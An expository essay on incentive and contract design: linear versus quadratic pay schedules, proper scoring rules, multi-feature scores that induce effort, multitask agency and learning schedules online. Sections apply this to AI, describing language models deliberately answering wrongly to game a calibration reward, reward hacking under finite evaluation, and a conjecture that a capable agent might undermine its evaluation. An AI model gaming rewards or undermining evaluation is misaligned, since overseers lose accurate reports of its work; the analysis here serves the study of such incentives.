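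Each extra degree adds a moment that the lower-effort mixture must match, so fewer actions fail the test. With m outcomes, two distributions with the same first m − 1 moments are identical, so at degree m − 1 the test becomes Hermalin and Katz's condition for unrestricted schedules.

### How much of the gap a quadratic closes

In the equal revenue table, the principal could keep only 1 with a linear schedule but 3.7 with an unrestricted one. A quadratic schedule lets her keep almost exactly 3.7. If she pays about 0.000996x² for an outcome of x, the agent gets 996.3 for an outcome of 1,000, just enough to cover its cost. It gets only 10 for an outcome of 100, which costs it 97.2 to produce. However, near 1,000 the schedule pays almost 2 for each extra unit, so it would reward padding.

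Quadratic schedules also fail in other constructions. In the five-action example from the previous section, the optimal schedule pays a huge bonus for an outcome of 1,000.01 and nothing for 0, 1,000 or 1,000.02. A parabola with a peak that sharp would be far below zero at an outcome of 0, which limited liability forbids. A parabola that keeps rising pays even more for 1,000.02, which tempts the agent to take the wasteful fifth action. The best quadratic therefore leaves the principal with about 1, no better than a linear schedule, while the optimal schedule leaves 3.7.

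Little theory covers the cases between these examples. Dütting and colleagues define polynomial schedules of every degree in their 2018 paper, but their theorems concern linear, affine and monotone schedules. A general bound on how much a principal loses by stopping at degree 2 or 3 would be useful, but the literature does not seem to contain one.

### When the principal knows the variance as well as the mean

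Linear schedules give the best guarantee when the principal knows only the means. A principal who knows the first d moments might similarly do best with a polynomial of degree d, because her payoff would then be the same under every distribution with those moments.

The guess is right in the running example. Suppose any outcome from 0 to 7 is possible, and the principal knows the mean and variance of each action but nothing else about the distributions. The schedule (x − 1)²/12 is never negative, and it pays 1.5 on average for action 2 and 2.5 for action 3. The agent takes action 3, and the principal keeps 3.5 whatever the distributions are. No schedule can guarantee more, because she can't rule out the original distributions, and 3.5 is the most she can get under them. Knowing the variances raises her guarantee from 3 to 3.5.

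The schedule dips slightly at the start, paying 1/12 for an outcome of 0 and nothing for a 1. If the agent can discard output, it will turn every 1 into a 0. Action 2 produces a 1 more often, so the agent then prefers action 2, and the principal's payoff drops to 1.96.

A few papers study the problem more generally, and they do not confirm the guess. Li and Kirshner (2021), in *Salesforce Compensation and Two‐Sided Ambiguity*, consider a firm and a salesperson who both have limited information about demand and plan for the worst. The full problem is too complex to solve, so they concentrate on what they call distribution-free contracts. The best of these is either linear or quadratic, depending on the index of dispersion (the variance divided by the mean).

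Li and Liang (2025) study farmland rental when only the mean and variance of the crop yield are known. The best contract is either a fixed share or a form of debt with a quadratic term if the farmer drafts it, and a hybrid of debt and a share if the landowner does. Knowing only the mean and variance therefore doesn't guarantee that a quadratic contract is optimal.

A principal who watches the work unfold can also measure volatility directly and base pay on it. In Sung (2018), *Optimal Contracting under Mean-Volatility Ambiguity Uncertainties*, the optimal contract generally has one part that depends on the outcome and another that depends on the volatility observed along the way. A principal who sees only a single final outcome cannot separate volatility from the outcome.

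### The price of curvature

Under the schedule x²/16, a guaranteed outcome of 4 gives the agent a reward of 1. An even gamble between 1 and 7 has the same average outcome but gives an expected reward of (1/16 + 49/16)/2 = 1.5625, which is 56.25% more. The difference of 0.5625 is the gamble's variance, 9, divided by 16.

*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) models an agent that chooses its effort and privately sees a provisional outcome. The agent can then, at no cost, replace that outcome with any gamble that has the same average, and the principal pays according to the final result. One of the paper's examples is an executive who expects to miss an earnings target and cuts maintenance or research, which raises this quarter's earnings but risks a large loss later.

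Wherever a schedule curves upwards, the agent gains by gambling between one point on each side. Its effective schedule is therefore the lowest concave curve (one whose slope never increases) that lies on or above the original. The same curve appeared in Zuo's proof, where the unknown distribution took the place of the agent's gamble.

In the running example, that curve for x²/16 is the straight line from (0, 0) to (7, 49/16), which is equivalent to a share of 7/16. An agent with a provisional outcome of 1, for instance, can take a one-in-seven chance of a 7 and otherwise end with 0, which raises its expected pay from 0.06 to 0.44. A share of 7/16 is too small to induce action 3, so the agent takes action 2.

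| Schedule | Principal's payoff without gambling | With free gambling |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 3 | 3 |
| x²/16 | 3.44 | 2.25 |
| (0, 0, 3) | 3.5 | 2.29 |

The principal loses because the agent gets the extra pay for 1s as well as for 7s, which weakens the incentive to take the more productive action. The gambling itself does not hurt her here, because it does not change the average outcome.

Barron and colleagues prove that an affine schedule is optimal if the agent can gamble, is risk-neutral and has limited liability. If the agent couldn't gamble, the principal would like to concentrate pay on the best outcomes, which makes the schedule curve upwards. Gambling rules that out, and a schedule that curves downwards motivates less effort for the same money, so a straight line is best. An affine schedule is optimal even if the principal likes risk, and it is the only optimal schedule if she dislikes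 risk.

This argument for linear pay does not rely on worst-case reasoning, because the principal knows everything except the agent's actions. The second moment is useful to her only if the agent cannot manipulate it.

A linear schedule can still be expensive if the agent can take gambles that risk large losses. Suppose the agent in the running example could also risk an outcome of −10. Pay cannot be negative, so a schedule with slope α has to start from zero at −10 and pay α(x + 10). At a slope of 1/2, the principal would pay 8 on average for an average outcome of 6. Her best choice is a slope of 1/4, which induces action 2 and leaves her only 0.5. Barron and colleagues find more generally that the principal asks for less effort as the worst possible loss grows.

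The agent can also exploit curvature through timing. Suppose a salesperson earns x²/16 for selling x units in a month. Selling 4 units in each of two months pays 2, but booking all 8 in the second month pays 4. Barron and colleagues show that this problem is mathematically equivalent to gambling if the contract treats every period alike, so the solution is again a linear schedule. They cite two empirical studies, by Paul Oyer and Ian Larkin, which found that salespeople on such plans concentrate their sales.

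### When some curvature is safe

Two changes to the model bring back curved schedules. One is to make the agent risk-averse. The agent's utility from pay, rather than the pay itself, must then not curve upwards. Under fairly mild conditions, the best schedule makes this utility a straight line for low outcomes and lets it flatten for high ones.

The other change is to assume that gambling costs the agent k for each unit of variance it adds. Barron and colleagues show that the best schedule is then a linear part plus a curved part, kx², that exactly matches the cost of gambling. More curvature would make gambling profitable, while less would give up a saving.

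In the running example, the best schedule for k up to 1/14 is (1/2 − 8k)x + kx², which gives the principal a payoff of 3 + 7k. When gambling is free (k = 0), she gets 3, the same as with a linear schedule. At k = 1/16 the linear term vanishes, so the schedule is x²/16 and her payoff is 3.4375. At k = 1/14 she reaches the unrestricted optimum of 3.5. A principal considering a convex schedule therefore needs to estimate how much it costs the agent to add risk.

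That cost may be low for an AI supplier. Many systems can produce either a cautious answer or a bold one with about the same amount of compute, and the user can't easily tell which the supplier attempted. If so, a convex schedule would be a poor choice for open-ended work.

### Where linear pay gives no incentive at all

Managing someone else's investments is a standard case in which a fixed share fails, because the manager who receives a share of the gains also chooses how much to invest. If the investor doubles the share, a risk-averse manager can halve the position and face the same personal gamble as before. Research is then worth the same to the manager at either share, so raising the share gives the manager no reason to do more of it.

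Sudipto Bhattacharya and Paul Pfleiderer proposed a quadratic contract for this problem in 1985. In a simple version, the manager reports a forecast f, the investor uses it to choose the position, and the manager receives a − b(r − f)² once the return r is known. Expected pay is highest when f is the return the manager actually expects, so the contract rewards honesty. Expected pay then equals a minus b times the remaining variance, so the contract also rewards research that reduces that variance.

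For example, suppose research cuts the standard deviation of the forecast error from 20 percentage points to 15. The variance falls from 400 to 225, so at $10 per squared point the manager's expected pay rises by $1,750, and the manager will do the research if it costs less than that. The constant a must be large enough to keep pay from going negative after a bad miss, which can make the contract expensive.

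Neal Stoughton compared linear and quadratic contracts in 1993. He found that linear contracts lead to a serious lack of effort, which quadratic contracts can overcome. Quadratic contracts come close to the ideal when the investor is very tolerant of risk.

The answer changes again if the manager controls the portfolio's risk directly. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, find that the optimal contract is then a fixed bonus for any return above a threshold. This is compatible with Barron and colleagues' result, even though a bonus encourages gambling, because Palomino and Prat's manager chooses from a limited family of risks. The agent in the other model can construct any gamble with the right average, including one that lands just above the threshold.

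### Paying for an honest probability

Forecasts of yes-or-no events give the simplest case in which a linear rule fails. Suppose the agent believes that an event has a probability of 0.7 and has to report a probability q. A linear rule pays q if the event happens and 1 − q if it does not. The agent then expects

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. Any agent that thinks the event more likely than not does best by claiming certainty.

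The quadratic rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, pays 1 − (q − a)², where a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a true probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The agent controls only the last term, which is zero when q = p.

| Report | Expected pay, linear rule | Expected pay, Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
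| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A scoring rule is *proper* if honest reporting maximises the expected score. Since the outcome a is either 0 or 1, the Brier payment equals (1 − q²) + (2q − 1)a, which is quadratic in the report q but affine in a. For any given q, the agent receives a fixed amount plus a bonus or penalty if the event happens. In effect, the principal offers a menu of affine schedules, and the agent reveals its belief by choosing one.

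The Brier rule also rewards spread, but of a more useful kind. Suppose the agent investigates, and its forecast moves from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. Its expected reward rises from 0.79 to 0.83, and the gain of 0.04 is the variance of its new forecasts. The agent can spread its honest forecasts only by learning something, unless it can affect the event, in which case it can also make its forecasts accurate by making the event predictable.

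### Training language models to state their confidence

That loophole matters when a language model forecasts whether its own answer is correct, because the model can guarantee failure by answering wrongly on purpose. Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and gives the model no incentive to admit doubt.

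Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q along with each answer, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The model maximises its expected reward by reporting q = p, which makes that reward p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

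If the reward for a correct answer is too small relative to the penalty, a model can earn more by failing on purpose. Suppose a correct answer earned only 1/2 before the penalty. An answer with a 40% chance of being right would then have an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, allowed this.

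The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt, even when a correct answer earns the full 1. With natural logarithms, the deliberately wrong answer earns more on average unless the attempt has at least about a 65% chance of success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the Brier score's advantage to the fact that it is bounded, but this is only part of the explanation, because the reward for a correct answer must still be large enough to outweigh the bounded penalty.

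Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers. They also tested the model on six other datasets.

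| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

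The model trained with the plain correctness reward was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions, and its calibration error was also 0.37. Its stated confidence did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. We would expect these results from a model that claims near-certainty every time.

The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The trained model's average Brier penalty was 0.21, compared with 0.37 under the correctness reward. Much of this improvement came from learning the average success rate, since a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have an average penalty of about 0.24. The smaller part came from telling hard questions from easy ones.

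After training on 15,000 mathematics problems, the method cut the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The separate classifier did equally well but requires running a second large model. A variant that first fine-tuned the model on worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty lowered the error to 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

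The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues added that prompt to the model trained on correctness alone, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model's error was 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis, and its answers were less than half as long.

The results on unfamiliar datasets are weaker. A calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. The method also calibrates the model's confidence only to whatever decides the reward. On HotpotQA, a program checked whether the answer matched the reference text exactly and counted a correct answer in different words as a failure, so the model learned to predict a match.

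## Several measured features: when a linear score does as well as any monotone one

Every schedule so far has based the reward on a single outcome. Many principals instead combine several measurements into one score, as a teacher does when she sets a final grade from a test and homework. These measurements may not capture what the principal cares about most. The teacher wants her students to learn the material, but she sees only their marks, which they can also raise by cheating.

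Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) prove in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that if a monotone score of several measurements makes an agent divide its effort in a particular way, some weighted sum of those measurements does too.

### Effort, features and scores

The agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several actions. Effort raises observable *features*, such as the two marks. If the agent puts effort xⱼ into action j, feature i takes the value

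Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …),

where the conversion rate αⱼᵢ is the amount that a unit of action j contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The principal knows the conversion rates and sees the features but not the effort. She announces a score that depends on the features, and the agent tries to make it as high as possible. Nothing in the model is random.

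A monotone score never falls when features rise, and there is always at least one feature whose increase would raise it, so the agent always has a reason to use its whole budget. A linear score is β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + …, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero.

A linear score is much more flexible here than linear pay based on a single outcome, because each feature has its own weight. Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* that if each feature stands for a possible outcome and the conversion rates are probabilities, the weight on a feature is the payment for that outcome. A linear score then corresponds to an unrestricted schedule, so the theorem does not support paying a fixed share. The teacher also loses nothing by giving high marks, so she only has to consider which actions she can induce, not how high the marks must be.

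### The classroom example

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example has three actions. Assume constant returns and one unit of effort:

| Action | Test mark per unit | Homework mark per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 2 | 2 |
| Cheat on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copy the homework | 0 | 3 |

A student will cheat on the test if only the test counts, and copy the homework if only the homework counts. Each of these raises one mark faster than studying does, but only studying raises both. Suppose the test has weight w and the homework 1 − w. Per unit of effort, studying earns 2, cheating on the test earns 3w and copying earns 3(1 − w). Studying is best if neither of the other two earns more than 2, so w must be between 1/3 and 2/3.

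If cheating and copying yield 5 per unit instead of 3, the student can match the marks from a unit of studying by spending 2/5 of a unit on each, which leaves 1/5 of a unit to raise both marks further. Every monotone score then rewards cheating and copying more than studying. The threshold is a rate of 4, where only equal weights make studying a best choice, and they leave the student indifferent between studying, cheating and copying.

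### Why weights are enough

The proof expresses this comparison as a linear program. For a target action j, the program minimises the total effort, spread over any actions, needed to produce at least as much of every feature as one unit of effort on j. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this minimum the action's *substitutability*. It is at most 1, because one unit of effort on j always meets the requirement.

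If the substitutability is below 1, no monotone score can prevent the agent from swapping the target action for something that takes less effort. The swap keeps every feature at least as high, and the agent can use the saved effort to raise its score.

If the substitutability equals 1, duality gives the weights for a linear score. The dual program chooses a non-negative weight for each feature to maximise what a unit of the target action earns, subject to no action earning more than 1. Its optimal value always equals the substitutability, so when that is 1, the chosen weights let the target action earn 1 while no other action earns more.

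In the classroom, with weights of 1/4 on each mark, studying earns 1 and cheating earns 3/4. At the higher cheating rate of 5, the weights can be at most 1/5 each, so studying earns at most 4/5 while cheating earns 1. A nonlinear monotone score cannot help, because linear scores fail only where a substitute takes less effort, and every monotone score fails there too.

Diminishing returns change the weights the teacher needs but not the criterion for whether a linear score works. Suppose that, when the student puts everything into studying, a little more work adds half as much to the test mark as to the homework mark. The teacher then has to double the test's weight relative to the homework's, so w must lie between 1/2 and 4/5 instead of between 1/3 and 2/3.

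The same method covers a mix of actions. Whether the principal can induce a mix depends only on which actions it contains, not on their proportions. She may be able to induce each of two actions alone but not both together. Suppose one wanted action raises the first feature by 3, another raises the second by 3, and an unwanted action raises both by 2. Half a unit of each wanted action yields 1.5 of each feature, but the agent can get the same result with 3/4 of a unit of the unwanted action.

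Averaging two good scores can therefore produce a bad one. In this example, putting all the weight on either feature induces a wanted action, but averaging the two scores gives each wanted action 1.5 and the unwanted action 2, so the agent chooses the unwanted one. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that when there are many actions, finding the largest set of wanted actions that one score can induce together is NP-hard.

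### What polynomial and threshold scores add

For a single agent with known conversion rates, a monotone score that uses squares, products or higher powers of the features cannot induce anything that a linear score cannot. Suppose the cheating rate is 5 and a teacher multiplies the two marks so that a student needs both. A student who splits the effort between cheating and copying gets 2.5 on each and scores 6.25, compared with 4 for studying. The same split also beats studying if the teacher counts only the lower mark.

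Adding curvature can also make a working score fail. At the original rate of 3, equal weights induce studying. If the teacher instead sums the squares of the marks, studying scores 4 + 4 = 8 and cheating on the test scores 9, because squaring rewards students who concentrate on one mark.

A pass mark does not quite meet the definition of monotone, since the reward is constant on either side of it. The impossibility result still applies if students prefer less effort, because a student who can pass with less effort by cheating will cheat. If studying takes the least effort, a pass mark can induce it, but only until the student passes. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open which scores are best when the principal can only pass or fail the agent.

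*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies a related problem in which agents learn about several subjects, report their beliefs and receive scores within fixed limits. In every case, at least one of two rules, a threshold rule or a capped sum of separate scores, comes within a constant factor of the best possible rule. A principal with a limited range of scores may therefore have good reason to use a threshold, even though it would gain her nothing in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

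Dropping monotonicity does not help the teacher in the example either. At a cheating rate of 5, she could give full credit for exactly 2 on both pieces of work and nothing for any other result. The student can get those marks with one unit of studying or 4/5 of a unit of cheating, so no rule based on marks can distinguish the two. The student is indifferent and might study if unused effort has no value, but will cheat given even a slight preference for using less effort.

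A non-monotone score does help if every substitute that takes less effort overshoots. Suppose the only shortcut yields 2.5 on the test and 3.75 on the homework per unit. Then 4/5 of a unit gives marks of 2 and 3, which no monotone score can rank below the 2 and 2 from studying. Giving credit only for 2 and 2 would leave the shortcut with no credit, unless the student can leave some homework answers blank. As with a single outcome, giving a lower reward for higher output has no advantage when the agent can hide output.

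### Random features and repeated evaluation

The theorem fails once features are random. Suppose careful work always earns 2 marks, while a shortcut that takes the same effort earns 0 or 5 with equal probability. Under any linear score, the shortcut earns a higher expected reward because it averages 2.5 marks. A pass mark of 2 rewards careful work every time and the shortcut only half the time. As in the previous section, curvature helps because it makes the expected reward depend on the spread of results.

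Scoring an agent repeatedly helps even when every rule is linear. In *Stateful Strategic Regression* (2021), the principal scores the same agent over several rounds with a linear rule for each. According to the summary in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), real improvement carries over to later rounds while gaming does not, so the principal can induce a wider range of good behaviour.

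Suppose there are two rounds, the cheating rate is 5, every mark has a weight of 1, and the student forgets nothing. Studying in the first round earns 4 in each round, or 8 in total, while cheating earns 5 once. The student therefore studies in the first round but cheats in the last, where studying earns only 4.

### One score for agents who differ

Alon and colleagues keep the features predictable but apply one score to agents with different conversion rates. They motivate this by fairness, since a teacher cannot easily give each student a personal grading scheme. In their first example, there are two types of student:

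| | Studying: test, homework | Cheating: test, homework |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4, p | 0, 9 |
| Type 2 | p, 4 | 9, 0 |

The teacher could easily handle either type alone, by grading type 1 only on the test and type 2 only on the homework. To make both study under one score, she depends on p:

- If p is at least 5, equal weights work. At p = 6, for instance, studying earns 10 and cheating 9.
- If p is at least 4 but below 5, no linear score works, but grading on the lower of the two marks does.
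- If p is below 4, no monotone score works.

The case p = 1 shows why. A student of type 1 can study and get marks of (4, 1), or split the effort and get (2, 5). To make this student study, the teacher must score (4, 1) at least as highly as (2, 5), and therefore higher than (1, 4). Type 2 is the mirror image, so the teacher must also score (1, 4) higher than (4, 1), and she cannot do both.

Alon and colleagues generalise this by saying that one agent can imitate another if it can match all the other's features while doing something unwanted. The score must then give the imitator at least as much for good behaviour as it gives the agent it could imitate. These requirements contradict each other if A and B can imitate each other and at least one of them can do so with something to spare. Longer cycles of imitation lead to the same contradiction. If there is no such cycle, some monotone score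 makes every agent behave well.

A monotone score can be far better than any linear one. Alon and colleagues construct a case, for any number of agents, in which a linear score can make at most one agent behave well, while a ladder of thresholds makes all of them do so. Each step of the ladder requires a value of 2 on a different feature, and harder steps earn more. Each agent can reach its own step only by behaving well, since cheating gets it only to lower steps.

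However, linear scores are easier to find. With a fixed number of features, an efficient algorithm finds the weights that make as many agents as possible behave well. For monotone scores, the same problem is NP-complete with only two features. Anyone who ranks many different AI agents on one public benchmark faces the same trade-off. A weighted average is easy to compute, but a nonlinear monotone score may make more agents behave well.

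### When conversion rates are unknown

The teacher also needs to know how well cheating works. If each kind of cheating yields h marks per unit, and h is between 2 and 4, the weight on the test must lie between 1 − 2/h and 2/h. That range is 1/3 to 2/3 at h = 3 and about 0.43 to 0.57 at h = 3.5. Equal weights work for every h up to 4, so they are the safe choice for a teacher who knows only that h is at most 4. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave to later work the general problem, in which the principal must learn the rates.

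*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent who wants to pass a linear test with a known threshold but may not know the weights or how changing one feature affects the others. In one example, a patient can lower a health risk through diet or medication, and the doctor prefers diet.

An agent that knows everything and pays a constant cost per unit of effort puts all its effort into the feature with the best return. Uncertainty can make it spread its effort. In one version, where cost depends on the squares of the efforts and the uncertainties are independent, the effort put into a feature is proportional to

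μ / (k₁ + k₂σ²),

where μ is the feature's expected effect on the score, σ² is the agent's uncertainty about that effect, and k₁ and k₂ are positive constants for the problem. A patient who is less sure about diet than about medication will therefore lean towards medication, even if both have the same expected effect. The doctor might do better to explain how much diet helps than to change the test.

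### Tasks that nobody measures

A task that raises no measured feature has a substitutability of zero, because the agent can replace it with doing nothing, so no score can induce it. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study what happens when an agent would do some such work anyway. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to test results. Critics of the proposal feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

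Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher skills, which it doesn't. Let b₁ and b₂ be the value of a little more effort on each, and let s, between 0 and 1, describe how far effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. With a simple quadratic cost and some effort on both tasks, the best rate of pay for test results is

(b₁ − s·b₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − s²)),

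where r is the teacher's risk aversion and σ² is the noise in the test.

When s is 1/2 and the test is exact, the best rate is 1/2 if the two skills are equally valuable. It would be 1 if the tasks did not compete. If higher skills are twice as valuable, the best rate is zero. If they are more valuable still, the formula gives a negative rate, but a teacher who can lower test results without effort would exploit that, so the practical answer is still zero.

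In a starker example from Holmström and Milgrom, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worth nothing to her. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and does not mind how it is divided between speed and care. With any bonus for speed, the builder puts all the effort into speed. The best linear contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the builder is risk-neutral.

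This may explain why employers use incentive pay less than one-task models predict. Holmström and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue but managers of similar company-owned stores usually received no explicit incentives. The franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason to protect it. Another remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone else.

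### Reward hacking under a finite evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this multitask argument to AI. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the principal wanted the score to reward. The paper has five axioms:

- Work has at least two dimensions of quality.
- The evaluation covers only some of them.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
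- The agent has limited resources.
- Every tool adds a dimension of quality and many pairs of tools add another, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

The result also depends heavily on an assumption about behaviour. The agent acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of the dimensions, each of which depends on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. If a dimension has weight w in the principal's goals and weight v in the reward, the agent gives it weight λv + (1 − λ)w if it is measured and (1 − λ)w if it is not. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward, rather than the principal's own goals, drives the agent.

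According to the first proposition, the agent puts too little effort into every unmeasured dimension, because the weight on those dimensions falls furthest below what the principal wants. Wang and Huang acknowledge that this is a case of Holmström and Milgrom's result.

They add an index, the agent's weight divided by the principal's, which a developer could estimate before releasing a system. A measured dimension can get too little effort even when the reward overweights it, contrary to their claim that it always gets too much. Suppose three dimensions each have a true weight of 1, quality is the square root of effort, and λ is 1/2. The reward gives the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 9, and ignores the third. The first dimension then gets only about a quarter of its ideal effort, because so much effort goes to the second.

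The second proposition says that the share of dimensions covered falls towards zero as tools multiply, unless spending on evaluation grows at least with the square of their number. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking must become steadily worse, but their model does not imply this. Suppose all dimensions matter equally, quality is again the square root of effort, and the reward covers one dimension with its correct weight. The share of achievable value that the principal loses is:

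| Dimensions | Agent driven equally by the reward and her goals | Agent driven only by the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 90% |

When λ is 1/2, one measured dimension among a hundred causes very little distortion. The danger depends on λ, which the paper does not estimate for any system.

The model also leaves out anything like studying, since each kind of effort improves only one dimension. The classroom teacher can induce learning without measuring it, because learning raises both marks. Wang and Huang accept that the distortion is weaker when one kind of effort improves several dimensions. Every score in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model is a single number, and a well-chosen one can still induce the right effort. This counts against Wang and Huang's argument that a single overall score controls only one dimension of quality.

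Wang and Huang report no experiments. They cite flattery and padded answers as patterns that fit their theory, and they propose testing it by giving the same model more tools and measuring its quality on dimensions outside the evaluation. Su's gaming rate, the share of claimed successes that are not real, could be one of the measures in that test. Wang and Huang's most worrying idea, that a sufficiently capable agent will start to undermine the evaluation itself, is a conjecture they support with only a partial argument.

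### A bad score or a bad measure

The substitution test helps a principal decide whether to measure something else or change the weights on what she already measures. Suppose a teacher grades only the test, and cheating raises the test mark by 3 per unit of effort while studying raises it by 2. Studying then has a substitutability of 2/3, so no bonus, threshold or power of the test mark will get the student to study. Adding the homework mark raises the substitutability to 1. If the homework has a weight of only 10%, the student still cheats, but the teacher can now fix this by changing the weights.

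In the boat-racing game from the first section, any score that rose with points alone would have favoured circling, so the designer needed to measure progress around the course as well. A different curve is worth trying when the features are random or when one score has to suit many agents. For a single agent with predictable features, the designer should first look for a feature that increases with the desired work but not with the shortcut.

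## Learning a good schedule by trial: why small classes are easier

A principal who hires agents for thousands of similar tasks can try a schedule, watch the outcomes and adjust, so she does not have to know the agents' costs in advance or plan for the worst case. She loses money on poor schedules while she learns, and how much she loses depends heavily on the class of schedules she searches.

### Regret and how fast it grows

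Suppose a new agent arrives in each of S rounds. The agents may differ in costs and abilities, but they all come from the same unknown population. The principal posts a schedule, the agent takes its best action, and she sees only the outcome. Values and payments lie between 0 and 1. Her *regret* is

S × (expected payoff per round from the best fixed schedule in the class) − (her total expected payoff over the S rounds).

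Oesterheld and Conitzer measured regret against what full knowledge and control would achieve. The benchmark here is the best schedule in the class, which is easier to match, especially for a small class whose best schedule may not be very good. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, S, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

*The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best possible regret for linear schedules over S rounds is of order S^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average loss per round is then S^(−1/3), so reaching 0.1 takes about 1,000 rounds. For bounded schedules over m outcomes, the paper proves a lower bound of S^(1−1/(m+2)). With ten outcomes, the bound is S^(11/12), so reaching an average loss of 0.1 takes at least about a trillion rounds.

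Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, correct this figure slightly. They prove that the exact rate is S^(m/(m+1)), again up to logarithmic factors. The proof by Zhu and colleagues did not count the outcome in which the agent produces nothing, and it also contains an error when there are more than two outcomes. The corrected rates give the following orders of magnitude, with all constants set to 1:

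| Class | Regret | Rounds for an average loss of 0.1 | Rounds for an average loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, any number of outcomes | S^(2/3) | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Bounded, 2 outcomes | S^(2/3) | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Bounded, 3 outcomes | S^(3/4) | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Bounded, 10 outcomes | S^(10/11) | 100 billion | 10²² |

At a million tasks a day, 100 billion rounds would take more than 270 years. If the agents' supplier replaces its model in the meantime, the principal has to start again.

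A linear schedule can therefore be the better choice even when the best linear schedule brings in less than the best schedule of any kind. In the running example, the gap is 0.5, or 1/14 once the top outcome of 7 is scaled to 1. At the rates in the table, a principal with three outcomes should switch to the larger class if she expects more than about 2,000 rounds. With ten outcomes and the same gap, she would need about four trillion rounds. These are worst-case rates, so a real problem may be much easier.

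Ai and colleagues conclude that grading results more finely slows learning, because each extra category adds a payment the principal must learn. If she merges ten grades into three, she can learn far faster, although the best schedule for three grades may be worse than the best one for ten.

### Why it is safe to pay too large a share

The jumps in the principal's payoff at the switching points make learning hard. In the running example, lowering the share from 1/4 to 0.24 cuts her payoff from 3 to 0, but raising it to 0.26 reduces her payoff by only 0.04, because a larger share never makes the agent less productive. On the scale from 0 to 1, overshooting the best share by ε loses her at most ε. Dütting and colleagues call this upward direction "safe".

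It leads to a simple method. The principal tries only the shares 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to 1. One of them lies at or just above the best share, so restricting herself to this grid costs her at most ε per round. She then has about 1/ε options with unknown average payoffs, which is a standard *bandit* problem, named after slot machines. Good bandit methods try every option a few times and then favour those that have done well or that she has rarely tried. With K options, their regret is about √(KS). Her total regret is therefore about

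εS + √(S/ε),

and the two terms are equal when ε = S^(−1/3), which gives S^(2/3). For 1,000 rounds, she would try eleven shares.

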